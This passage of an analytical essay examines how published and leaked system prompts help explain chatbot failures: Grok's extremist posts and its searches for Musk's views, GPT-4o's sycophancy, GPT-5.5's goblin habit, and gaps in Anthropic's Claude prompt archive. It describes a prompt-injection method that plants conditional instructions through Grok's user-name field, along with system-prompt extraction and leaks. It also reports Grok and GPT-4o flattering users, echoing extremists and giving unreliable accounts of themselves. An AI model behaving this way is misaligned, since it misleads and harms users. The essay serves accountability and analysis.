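An outside test could therefore support xAI's account more easily than refute it. If the three lines made a Grok model imitate extremist threads, the account would become more plausible. A null result would be weaker evidence, because the test might have used the wrong weights or omitted part of the context.

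### Ian Bicking's objection

On 10 July, before xAI gave its explanation, Willison's best guess at the cause was the two published lines. The programmer Ian Bicking called this credulous, arguing that a small prompt edit cannot push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Willison called the point astute and added that, even if the edit had unlocked the behaviour, this would reflect a much looser approach to safety at xAI than at other companies. *Simon Willison's Weblog* (2026) records the exchange. Mowshowitz was similarly confident that the "politically incorrect" line would not have caused such behaviour in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. His default explanation was fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples.

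Bicking was probably right to doubt that one mild sentence was enough to cause the failure. xAI soon put versions of the sentence back. The new @grok prompt again permitted politically incorrect claims, this time supported by "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the original wording in the prompt for Grok 4. Later press accounts describe no return of the Hitler posts, but this isn't a clean test because xAI had by then rebuilt the surrounding system and released a new model.

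The deprecated block is harder to dismiss. Under xAI's explanation, Grok was told to reflect the tone of a thread in which people were already posting extremist material. The instructions did not have to mention Jews or Hitler, because users supplied those references. But this explains some posts better than others. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that some Nazi references appeared without any prompting.

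Willison's remark about safety still applies even if xAI correctly identified the lines. The company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", which is reasonable in that the update did not change the weights, but the weights could still have determined how Grok responded to the update. A tester could measure their contribution by giving the same block and threads to several companies' models. If Grok failed in 5% of replays and the others almost never did, either removing the block or training the model better would have prevented most of the posts. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

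A change in the weights is also possible. In June, Musk had asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, and the replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read mentions speculation that xAI had trained Grok on this material, but notes that retraining is expensive. He also relays Walls's suggestion that X was running Grok 4 before its official launch. Walls's evidence was that @grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to identify with Musk in other ways.

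xAI said that no other service using its models was affected, and Mowshowitz likewise found no reports of trouble in the private Grok tab on X. If both versions ran on the same weights, the cause lay somewhere in the configuration of the public bot. If Walls was right, the weights differed as well, and the comparison settles much less. Grok once more offered an explanation of its own. On Tuesday afternoon it called the posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", which is hard to square with the statement xAI later made.

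### Why a published template does not fix the text

The repository's files are prompt templates written in Jinja, a language that lets a template include blanks to fill in and text that appears only under certain conditions. In the Grok 3 file from May, a sentence about searching the web and X appears only if a setting named disable_search is off, and a passage about remembering earlier conversations appears only if enable_memory is on. These two settings produce four prompts from one file. Anyone can work out all four, but a screenshot of a bad answer does not show which one the model received.

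The difference is larger when the template's blanks accept free text. In December 2024 Willison summarised work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had noticed that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. An attacker could therefore plant conditional instructions, for example that if the user's name was Johann Rehberger, Grok should claim Einstein thought the Earth was flat. Other users would get normal answers to the same question, and someone investigating a complaint from Rehberger would find nothing wrong in the template.

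An operator can use a blank in the same way. Suppose a template ends with a space for extra instructions, which the software leaves empty on Monday and fills with a new paragraph on Tuesday. The published file is identical on both days. Software can also add text after filling in the template, which fits xAI's description of the July failure. The templates on GitHub can therefore be accurate while the model receives instructions that nobody outside the company has seen, and reproducing an answer requires the full text the model received.

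Publishing system prompts can also make leaked prompts less useful as a check. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to print its instructions. Another user then got it to output what looked like a system prompt, but Willison warned that the model might have found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4 online. A leaked prompt that matches the published one could therefore be a copy of it, so the match would not establish what the running model had received.

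### What the dated prompts did let outsiders test

The repository's history did make one large experiment possible, which The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. The New York Times ran the prompts that xAI had used at different times through Grok's developer interface and asked 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. When asked which side of American politics had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose with the 16 May prompt but named the left with the 6 July prompt.

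By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, and found it considerably more neutral.

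This is much better evidence about prompts than a collection of screenshots, because the reporters asked the same questions under each version. It suggests that ordinary prompt edits can shift Grok's opinions substantially, though unevenly and sometimes in the opposite direction from the one apparently intended. It is weak evidence about the Hitler posts, because the published prompts lacked the deprecated block and a survey question does not resemble a thread of extremist replies.

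### The repository after July 2025

For a time xAI kept the repository reasonably current. The Times could use separate versions from 6, 8, 11 and 15 July. When xAI corrected Grok 4's tendency to search for Musk's views, it announced the prompt edits and pointed to GitHub, where Willison matched them to individual commits.

xAI published Grok prompts regularly in the months before November 2025, but the July instructions were missing. The Future of Life Institute therefore overstated xAI's disclosure when it wrote in November that the company "regularly releases the full text" of the prompts used across its Grok products. The published prompts also did not cover every product. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was exposing instructions for a romantic anime character, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. None of these personas matches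 any of the five groups of prompts that the institute listed in the repository.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes what it calls a silent update to Grok. The researchers tested four models between 27 October and 3 November, and when they returned on 8 November, Grok's behaviour had changed. The weights or filters could have been updated without a new prompt, so even a complete prompt repository might not have shown the change.

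The commits then appear to have stopped. On 31 May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, listed the last commit as "6 months ago", or around the end of November 2025. The page still described the repository as actively updated, but rated its activity "Inactive".

Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory publishing the system prompts of its chat products. This is too strong if taken literally, because xAI's old files were still public, but it was close to the truth about current practice, since xAI had apparently added nothing for about five months. The updates stopped between the institute's praise and Willison's statement, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

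xAI's published prompts had not kept up with its newer models. xAI had published a prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast, as shown by the text *Just Ask* used to check its extraction methods. But outsiders were relying on a community collection of leaked prompts for Grok 4.2, which *System Prompts Leaks* listed as xAI's latest model in April 2026. In September 2026, *Configuration, Not Conscience*, a study of four such collections, found that no other company in its material published a dated archive comparable to Anthropic's.

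xAI did release more prompts in July 2026, in a separate repository for its coding tool Grok Build. It did so a day after users discovered that the tool could upload entire directories from their computers to xAI's storage. The files include the main system prompt and another for subagents, which are helper processes that take on part of a task. As of 15 July the whole repository consisted of a single commit, so a developer whose copy of Grok Build had misbehaved in June could not look up the instructions it had been using.

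## Grok 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5: prompt edits that covered failures in the model

In the Grok episodes of February, May and early July 2025, xAI blamed text that had got into the model's input. A prompt edit can also hide a failure caused by training. Something similar happened when Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, when ChatGPT flattered its users, and when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins.

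### Cause and cover

A passage in a prompt causes a failure if removing only that passage makes the failure much rarer. A passage covers a failure if removing it brings the failure back. Complaints will stop whether an operator deletes a harmful line or adds a corrective one, so the end of the complaints doesn't show which change the operator made.

The table uses invented failure rates to compare them.

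| Configuration | Old prompt causes the failure | New prompt covers the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Product before the edit | 30% | 30% |
| Product after the edit | 2% | 2% |
| Same weights with neither prompt | 2% | 30% |

A tester cannot tell the two explanations apart by running more replays in the product, because the failure rate there is the same under both. With neither prompt in place, twenty replays would usually be enough to tell a 30% rate from a 2% rate.

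An instruction to avoid flattery can reduce flattery whatever caused it. If a failure disappears after an operator adds such an instruction, this shows little more than that the model responds to the instruction. Many edits also remove text, so it is unclear whether the deletion or the addition helped. A line in the prompt may also have been harmless with the old weights but harmful with the new ones. The operator could then stop the failure by changing either the line or the weights, so both are arguably causes.

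### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI launched Grok 4 on the evening of Wednesday 9 July 2025, the day after Grok's posts praising Hitler. The model could search the web and X while working on an answer, and the product let users read a log of these steps. Within two days users had noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions first. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in the reply concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). That is a share of the citations in one answer, so it gives no indication of how many answers were affected. The news agency AFP asked whether humans should colonise Mars, and Grok began by looking for Musk's latest posts on the subject, as eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reported.

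Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he paid for a subscription and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, then answered "Israel". When another user sent the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Willison's result shows that the failure was real, but reproducing it once in one attempt excludes only failure rates below 5% at the 95% confidence level.

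Willison then looked for an instruction that would explain the searches. He asked Grok to print its system prompt and found no reference to Musk in it. The prompt included an instruction to find sources representing all sides of controversial questions. It also allowed Grok to reveal its instructions when a user explicitly asked, which Willison took as a sign that xAI wasn't trying to hide them. He posted a copy on GitHub as simonw (2025), where a commenter pointed out that it lacked the descriptions of Grok's tools. Willison had separately asked for the search tool's instructions, which didn't mention Musk either.

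This is useful negative evidence, though Grok might have left out a sentence, or xAI's software might have added one that Grok did not print. Grok's answers also count somewhat against a standing instruction to consult Musk. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the request for one word and wrote a long reply with a table of arguments from both sides. It also did not mention Musk when asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). An instruction limited to political opinions would also fit these results, and chance may explain some of the differences because most of the results come from single runs.

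Willison's best guess was that the behaviour came from the model's sense of its own identity. On his account, Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so a request for its opinion often led it to consider Musk's. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. Other people expected to find a prompt edit, which was reasonable after the previous five months. Fast Company Middle East quoted one comment that strange behaviour like this had in the past been "due to system prompt changes".

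Even if Willison was right, the system prompt could have contributed without naming Musk. Its first line identified the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI", and a later one encouraged deep and wide searches of X. Deleting either line might have made the searches for Musk less common. Willison could rule out an explicit instruction by reading the text he had, but measuring the influence of the other lines would have required removing them and rerunning the same prompts.

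### xAI's counter-instructions and the surname failure

By 13 July xAI had added a comment about subjective questions to Grok's system prompt. According to The Decoder, the comment told Grok not to derive its preferences automatically from the public statements of its developers, Musk in particular. In it, xAI wrote that this behaviour was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". This is unusually direct evidence that a prompt edit covered a failure in the model, because xAI acknowledged the failure in the edit itself.

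On 15 July xAI announced further changes. It explained that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4 from xAI, so it searched for what Musk or the company had said to align itself with them. This explanation closely matches the guess Willison had published four days earlier. xAI described changes to the prompts and promised further adjustments, but did not mention the repair to the model.

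The main addition, which Willison (2025) copied from the GitHub commit, was an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". The mention of "past Grok" meant that the instruction also covered the run in which Grok had looked for its own earlier statements. Business Ghana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI also seemed to have removed the permission to be politically incorrect and a line about a dry sense of humour, and had added text about using diverse sources. Comparing Grok before and after the update would therefore measure the effect of the whole edit. To measure the effect of the line about Musk, a tester would have to add only that line to the prompt of 11 July.

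xAI used the same announcement to explain a second failure. On 13 July Riley Goodside had posted that Grok 4 Heavy, a version costing $300 a month, would return its surname and no other text. The surname was "Hitler", as Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* explained. According to xAI, the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

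This failure depended on search results as well as on the model. The posts of 8 July had given rise to the meme, and the model treated the meme as information about itself. With search switched off, or with results from a week earlier, the same weights might have given a harmless answer. A model that relied less on strangers' jokes about its name would probably also have avoided this failure.

xAI addressed the surname problem in a separate commit to a different template file. The new text told Grok that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" about its identity, behaviour or preferences, and that it should avoid searching in such cases. xAI later appended the words "even when asked". It did not explain the addition, but the likely reason is that users could still trigger the search by requesting one.

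Before these edits, a user who asked the product for its opinion on a political conflict would sometimes see it search for Musk's views, and one who asked Heavy for its surname might get "Hitler". Both results should have become rarer afterwards, but xAI published no failure rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Developers could also use Grok 4 without the consumer product's prompt, but Willison noted at launch that they couldn't read the model's reasoning. They would have had to look at its searches instead. Without a search tool, the model couldn't have retrieved Musk's posts or the meme, so a clean result would be due to the missing tool. If xAI's explanation is right, the model would search for Musk again when it had search and no counter-instructions. The surname answer is harder to predict, because later searches would also find news articles about the failure, and some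 of those might lead the model to the right answer.

### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version praised almost anything that users told it. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the usual term for this tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's two accounts and a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, establish the order of events:

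- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began rolling out the new weights, and finished the next day.
- Sunday 27 April, late at night: it changed the system prompt.
- Monday 28 April: it began returning users to the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.
- Tuesday 29 April: Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day, as The Decoder (2025) reported. OpenAI published its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on the same day, according to a copy on its developer forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).
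- Friday 2 May: it published the longer second account.

A user who resent a prompt on the Monday to reproduce a flattering answer might have got the new weights with the edited system prompt, or the old weights if the rollback had already reached that user. Both versions were called GPT-4o. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wished OpenAI had given the new version an official identifier, and resorted to calling it "GPT-4o-new".

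The text of the prompt edit became public through leaks. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the change. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets the two texts side by side. The older one told ChatGPT to adapt to the user over the course of a conversation and "try to match the user's vibe". The newer one replaced this with instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI had removed a plausible cause and added a plausible remedy in the same edit. Separating their effects would require testing the model with the old passage, the new passage, both, and neither.

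At first the older prompt seemed to have caused the sycophancy. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote", and Willison's post accordingly blamed the older prompt. He later added a correction. OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase about matching the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. Willison (2025) called the edit a temporary fix in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

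The age of the phrase is better evidence of the cause than the effect of removing it. If ChatGPT had used the phrase for some time without extreme flattery, the phrase alone was not enough to produce it, and the new weights are the obvious difference. The new weights could still have made the phrase more harmful, since an instruction to match the user's tone might have a larger effect on a model that is already prone to flattery. OpenAI's denial doesn't quite exclude this, and the company released no failure rates for the different combinations of weights and prompts.

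OpenAI attributed the fault to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which one or more reward signals score the model's answers and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. The April update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The explanation isn't based on a published ablation.

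Before the launch, OpenAI also had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, so even someone with all its pre-launch scores would have had trouble saying how much more often the new version flattered people. The company's other automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

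Rerunning a reported prompt in ChatGPT between 25 and 27 April would probably have reproduced the flattery. After the system prompt edit that Sunday, it would have done so less often, even though the weights had not changed. After the rollback, a rerun would also be expected to give good answers, because the older weights were back. OpenAI's first account lists system prompts among the things it would keep refining, so some version of the new wording may have stayed in place. A tester who saw no flattery in May could not tell whether the older weights or the prompt was responsible.

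Developer access might also have misled a tester. ChatGPT used a custom version of GPT-4o that had received five major updates since its launch. A developer who requested an older snapshot by name, without ChatGPT's prompt, would have tested different weights and probably got balanced answers. The developer could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the missing prompt explained the difference. Isolating the prompt's effect required the weights of 25 April without ChatGPT's instructions, and OpenAI did not say in either account whether developers could ever request those weights. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, so a test on a new account could have understated what those users had experienced.

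### The goblins in GPT-5.5

In April 2026, OpenAI's coding tool Codex included an instruction for GPT-5.5 never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were unambiguously relevant. Willison quoted the instruction on 28 April in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. A day later OpenAI published an investigation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which is the most detailed public account of how a failure in these cases arose in training.

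OpenAI first clearly saw the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". The system prompt for that setting instructed the model to be a playful and wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

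OpenAI also examined the reward signal it had used to train the Nerdy personality, though an investigator with only these figures might have blamed the Nerdy prompt and stopped there. Its staff used Codex to compare outputs that contained the creature words with outputs from the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

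OpenAI also tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, though they started much lower without the prompt. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present, so it concluded that the habit had spread to responses without it.

OpenAI described a feedback loop that could have reinforced this. The model's own rewarded answers, some of which mentioned goblins, ended up among the examples used to train it further. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

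The Nerdy prompt therefore contributed to GPT-5.4's goblin mentions. When OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell, as expected if the prompt had been triggering a learned habit. But the prompt was not necessary for the habit, because GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without it. OpenAI had by then removed the reward signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added the instruction.

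Before that edit, someone replaying suitable conversations in Codex would have had a fair chance of seeing the model mention a goblin. Afterwards the chance should have been lower, even though the weights still had the same tendency. OpenAI mentioned the new instruction only for Codex, so someone who tried to reproduce a Codex complaint in ChatGPT could have seen the habit again in a model of the same name, although the two products also differ in their tools and in the subjects people discuss.

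OpenAI's investigation includes a command that copies the GPT-5.5 instructions from a file on the user's own computer, deletes every line containing the word "goblins", and starts Codex with what remains. Testers can use it to run an ablation, comparing the same requests with and without the instruction while the model and tool descriptions stay the same. Outsiders had nothing like it for Grok 4 or GPT-4o. If goblins appear in 10% of answers without the instruction, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI published no such rates for Codex, and they would depend on the wording of the requests, since a dry question about a spreadsheet may never lead the model to use a metaphor.

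Calling the model directly through OpenAI's developer interface would also avoid the Codex instruction, but it may not remove every hidden prompt. In August 2025 Willison asked an earlier model, GPT-5, for the current date through that interface, and it answered correctly although he had not supplied it. It still gave the date, in French, when he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, so some text he had not written was evidently reaching the model. Another user extracted what appeared to be that text, including a setting for answer length, and Willison thought it was probably accurate. A hidden preference for short answers could make playful metaphors rarer, so a low goblin count through the developer interface would not necessarily mean that the habit had gone. In the Codex test, any such text would be present both with and without the goblin instruction, so it could not by itself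 explain a difference between the two sets of answers.

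## Claude's published and leaked prompts compared

Anthropic began publishing Claude's system prompts in August 2024, nine months before xAI opened its GitHub repository. The first entries covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all dated 12 July 2024, and Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, noted Anthropic's promise to add later changes. The archive now holds several dated prompts for some models. Outsiders have also collected leaked prompts for many of the same models. Comparing the two sets can show how much of Claude's instructions the official record leaves out and how far the leaks can be trusted to fill the gap.

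### What the archive covers and omits

The archive covers the prompts for Claude's website, desktop apps and mobile apps. Anthropic leaves out the prompts for its programming tool Claude Code and for Claude Cowork, an assistant for office tasks. Developers who use the same models through Anthropic's developer interface don't get the app prompt. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) reports that when he asked Opus 4 through that interface which model it was, it answered only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic. The app's prompt gives the exact version.

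Even for the apps, the archive has only part of the text. According to Anthropic's current *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including those with search on, use unpublished versions. An older copy of the page doesn't mention this, so its readers could easily have assumed that everyone received the published text.

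Anthropic has sometimes published the version of a prompt used in chats with web search. In a copy of its *System prompts* from autumn 2025, the prompt for Haiku 4.5 instructs Claude to suggest that users turn on web search for recent news, while the one for Sonnet 4.5 instructs Claude to search without asking permission. Someone comparing the two models' answers about an election could mistake this difference in settings for a difference between the models. According to Copes in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, an entry for Sonnet 3.5 from November 2024 contained two similar sets of instructions, one for text chats and one for chats with images.

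The largest omission from the published prompts is the tool descriptions. In a leaked copy of the Claude 4 prompt from May 2025, Willison counted 6,471 tokens of instructions for the search tool alone after the published part. These set out when Claude should search and allowed from zero to more than five searches, depending on the question.

Anthropic can also add text during a conversation. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its page for that model, reproduces the prompts in English. The prompts name six reminders that the company may send to the model, for example when a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) reacts to something the user wrote. The reminder for long conversations goes at the end of the user's message. The prompts don't include the wording of any of the six.

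An instruction may disappear from the archive of published prompts but remain in use. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5 allowed the model to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, and the prompt for Fable 5.1 omitted this rule. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked the new model about ending conversations. Its answer described several attempts to redirect the user, then a warning, and attributed these rules to a separate block that follows the core prompt. A chatbot's account of its instructions is weak evidence, as the Grok episodes showed, but this procedure differs from the old published one, so Claude was not simply repeating the earlier prompt.

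### How Willison made the archive browsable

The archive was originally one long page, which made changes hard to see. In April 2026 Willison split it into files for each model and model family and loaded them into Git, a version-tracking system. Readers can now compare any two versions with the added and removed words marked. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, explains that he gave the versions artificial commit dates that match the dates in Anthropic's headings. He rebuilt the collection in September, after Anthropic had moved to one page per model. He also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to add automatic summaries of each change, because he did not trust Claude to summarise its own instructions.

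The artificial dates make this weaker evidence than an ordinary commit history. They are copied from the dates Anthropic printed, so readers can't use them to tell whether the company posted a prompt late or altered an old entry before Willison copied it.

Comparing prompts can rule out some explanations for a reported failure. In May 2025, the published prompts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differed only in the description of the model and one full stop. If Opus 4 gave a bad answer and Sonnet 4 a good one, the published instructions almost certainly didn't cause the difference.

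### Edits to models already in service

On 19 November 2025, Anthropic edited the prompts of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were already in use. Anthropic had previously instructed Claude to respond normally to rude users and mention the thumbs-down button. The new passage, which also appears in the Opus 4.5 prompt, states that Claude "doesn't need to apologize" and "can insist on kindness and dignity" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who insulted Sonnet 4.5 on 18 November and another who repeated the insult two days later would have seen the same model name but could have received quite different replies.

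The record of this edit may also be incomplete. In September 2026, Willison wrote about the reorganised archive and mentioned only two entries for Haiku 4.5, from October 2025 and January 2026. Either he left out the November version or the archive no longer included it.

Opus 4.7 has had three published prompts, dated 16 April, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The October version added a rule that Claude should decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". It made explicit that the ban on help with weapons covers conventional weapons and designs that a user assembles over many messages. It also added a rule that Claude should not give a dose of over-the-counter medicine for a child from memory if it cannot look up the product's label.

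Suppose a parent using Claude with web search off in June was given a wrong dose for a toddler and posted a screenshot. A journalist who repeated the question in November should have seen Claude direct them to the label or a pharmacist. The dated prompts give a good explanation for the difference, which might otherwise have made the screenshot look fabricated.

The edit of 9 November was much smaller. It added Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched the same day (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026), to the product list and shortened a description of that model's extra safety measures. If Opus 4.7 became more reluctant to discuss medicine between 1 and 10 November, this edit is unlikely to be the cause, at least in chats that used the published prompt.

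### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Anthropic changes more of the system prompt at once when it releases a new model. Willison's (2026) *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* compares the prompts of 5 February and 16 April 2026. Several additions concern refusals. After declining a request on child safety grounds, Claude should treat the rest of the conversation with extreme caution. It should not give precise diet or exercise figures to a user who shows signs of disordered eating, and it may decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue.

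Under other additions, Claude should keep answers short and attempt a task before asking about minor details. It should also check for a suitable tool before saying that it lacks access to something, such as the user's calendar.

Suppose Opus 4.6 gave a one-word verdict on a politician and Opus 4.7 answered the same question with three balanced paragraphs. The published prompt change would lead us to expect this difference, but the model's weights changed at the same time, so the prompt change is only a possible cause.

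Deletions are harder to interpret. Anthropic dropped a reminder that Donald Trump was president, which Opus 4.7 no longer needed because its knowledge extended to January 2026. It also dropped a ban on the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and Willison presumed that the new model had lost the habit. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, had reasoned similarly about Claude 4, whose prompt was nearly identical to Claude 3.7's except that Anthropic had removed short instructions against well-known blunders. Breunig regarded those instructions as temporary fixes.

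Such a deletion doesn't show that training has solved the problem. The Fable 5.1 prompt banned the same three words again less than five months later. The Claude 4 prompt left out an earlier instruction meant to help with altered versions of classic riddles, and Willison found that Sonnet 4 still got one of them wrong.

### Five matched pairs

Hobbyists keep several public collections of leaked prompts. One, system_prompts_leaks, had 22 contributors and about 70,500 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub, according to Trendshift's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks*. Constantinos Patsakis and two colleagues merged this collection with three others for their September 2026 study, *Configuration, Not Conscience*. They collected the files in June and July 2026 and ended up with 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Of these, 31 were prompts published by Anthropic, which system_prompts_leaks stores alongside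 the leaks. The rest were leaked or reconstructed.

The researchers used a program to sort paragraphs by function based on the words they contained. About 58% of the classified words concerned tools and protocols, and about 5% concerned safety. The program is fairly crude and sorted only 35 of 48 test paragraphs correctly. A separate count of rules with emphatic words such as NEVER or CRITICAL showed a similar imbalance, with 639 about tools and 56 about harmful content.

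For five Claude models the researchers had both a published and a leaked prompt:

| Model | Words in published prompt | Words in leaked prompt | Share of published five-word sequences found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
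| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

On average, the leaked prompts were 6.6 times as long as the published ones. Safety policy made up 34.5% of the published text and 8.9% of the leaked text, while tools and protocols made up 17.1% and 57.2%. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,100 words on safety in a published prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one, so the safety share is smaller in the leaked prompts because their tool instructions are so long.

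The last column of the table is a measure called containment:

containment = (five-word sequences of the published text that also occur in the leaked text) / (all five-word sequences of the published text)

Suppose a published prompt consisted of one invented sentence, "Claude asks at most one question in each reply to a user". Its twelve words form eight overlapping five-word sequences, starting with "Claude asks at most one" and "asks at most one question". If the leaked version has "within" instead of "in", the rule means the same, but the five sequences that include that word no longer match. The other three still match, so containment is 3/8, or about 38%.

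The figure for Sonnet 4.6 therefore does not imply that 62% of the leaked core is missing or wrong. If a share q of the words differed, scattered at random, about (1 − q)⁵ of the sequences would still match. A containment of 38% would then correspond to changes in about 18% of the words, and 76% to about 5%. Missing paragraphs could produce the same figures, so containment alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart. The researchers treated Sonnet 4.6 as an outlier. One innocent explanation is that the leak came from one of Anthropic's unpublished versions, since a prompt for chats with search on should differ from one for chats with search off.

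Containment also doesn't measure the accuracy of text that a leak adds to the published prompt. A file with the whole published prompt followed by 17,000 words of nonsense would score 100%. The scores of 76% to 94% are good evidence that four of the leaks reproduce most of the core prompt. They are only indirect evidence that the leaked tool instructions are accurate, because that inference assumes that whoever recovered the core accurately probably did about as well with the rest.

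### Why leaked versions change so much

The researchers also counted the words added and removed between consecutive versions, so a replaced word counts twice. The average was 1,319 words across 12 published Sonnet prompts and 1,424 across the published Opus prompts. It was 15,049 in a chain of leaked Claude prompts from CL4R1T4S, Pliny the Liberator's collection.

Some of this gap exists because the leaked prompts are longer. If they are 6.6 times as long and Anthropic revised all parts of its instructions equally, the leaked chain should show about 8,700 words per step. The actual figure is much higher, and the researchers interpret the gap as evidence of "instability in the leak record". Successive leaks can come from different people with different settings. If one collector had search and file tools switched on and the next did not, thousands of words would disappear between the two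 files without any edit by Anthropic. Recovering only part of a prompt would have the same effect.

The largest change between consecutive leaked prompts, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, supports their interpretation. It adds 16,946 words and removes 9,959, and most of the additions concern tools. But Willison got a list of 23 tools from Claude two days after Opus 4.7 came out, and he didn't think the list had changed since Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have rewritten the tools' descriptions and kept their names, but it seems more likely that the two leaked files captured different parts of the prompt.

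Even two exact copies made in the same hour might differ. The later prompts for Opus 4.7 describe the visible tool list as partial because Claude loads many tools only when it needs them, so the tool descriptions in the full context depend on what the user has asked so far.

Claude's successive published system prompts provide a baseline for checking leaked copies, which ChatGPT lacks. The leaked ChatGPT prompts changed by an average of 9,632 words from one version to the next, but without dated originals from OpenAI, nobody outside the company can tell how much of that was real editing.

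### Judging a leaked prompt

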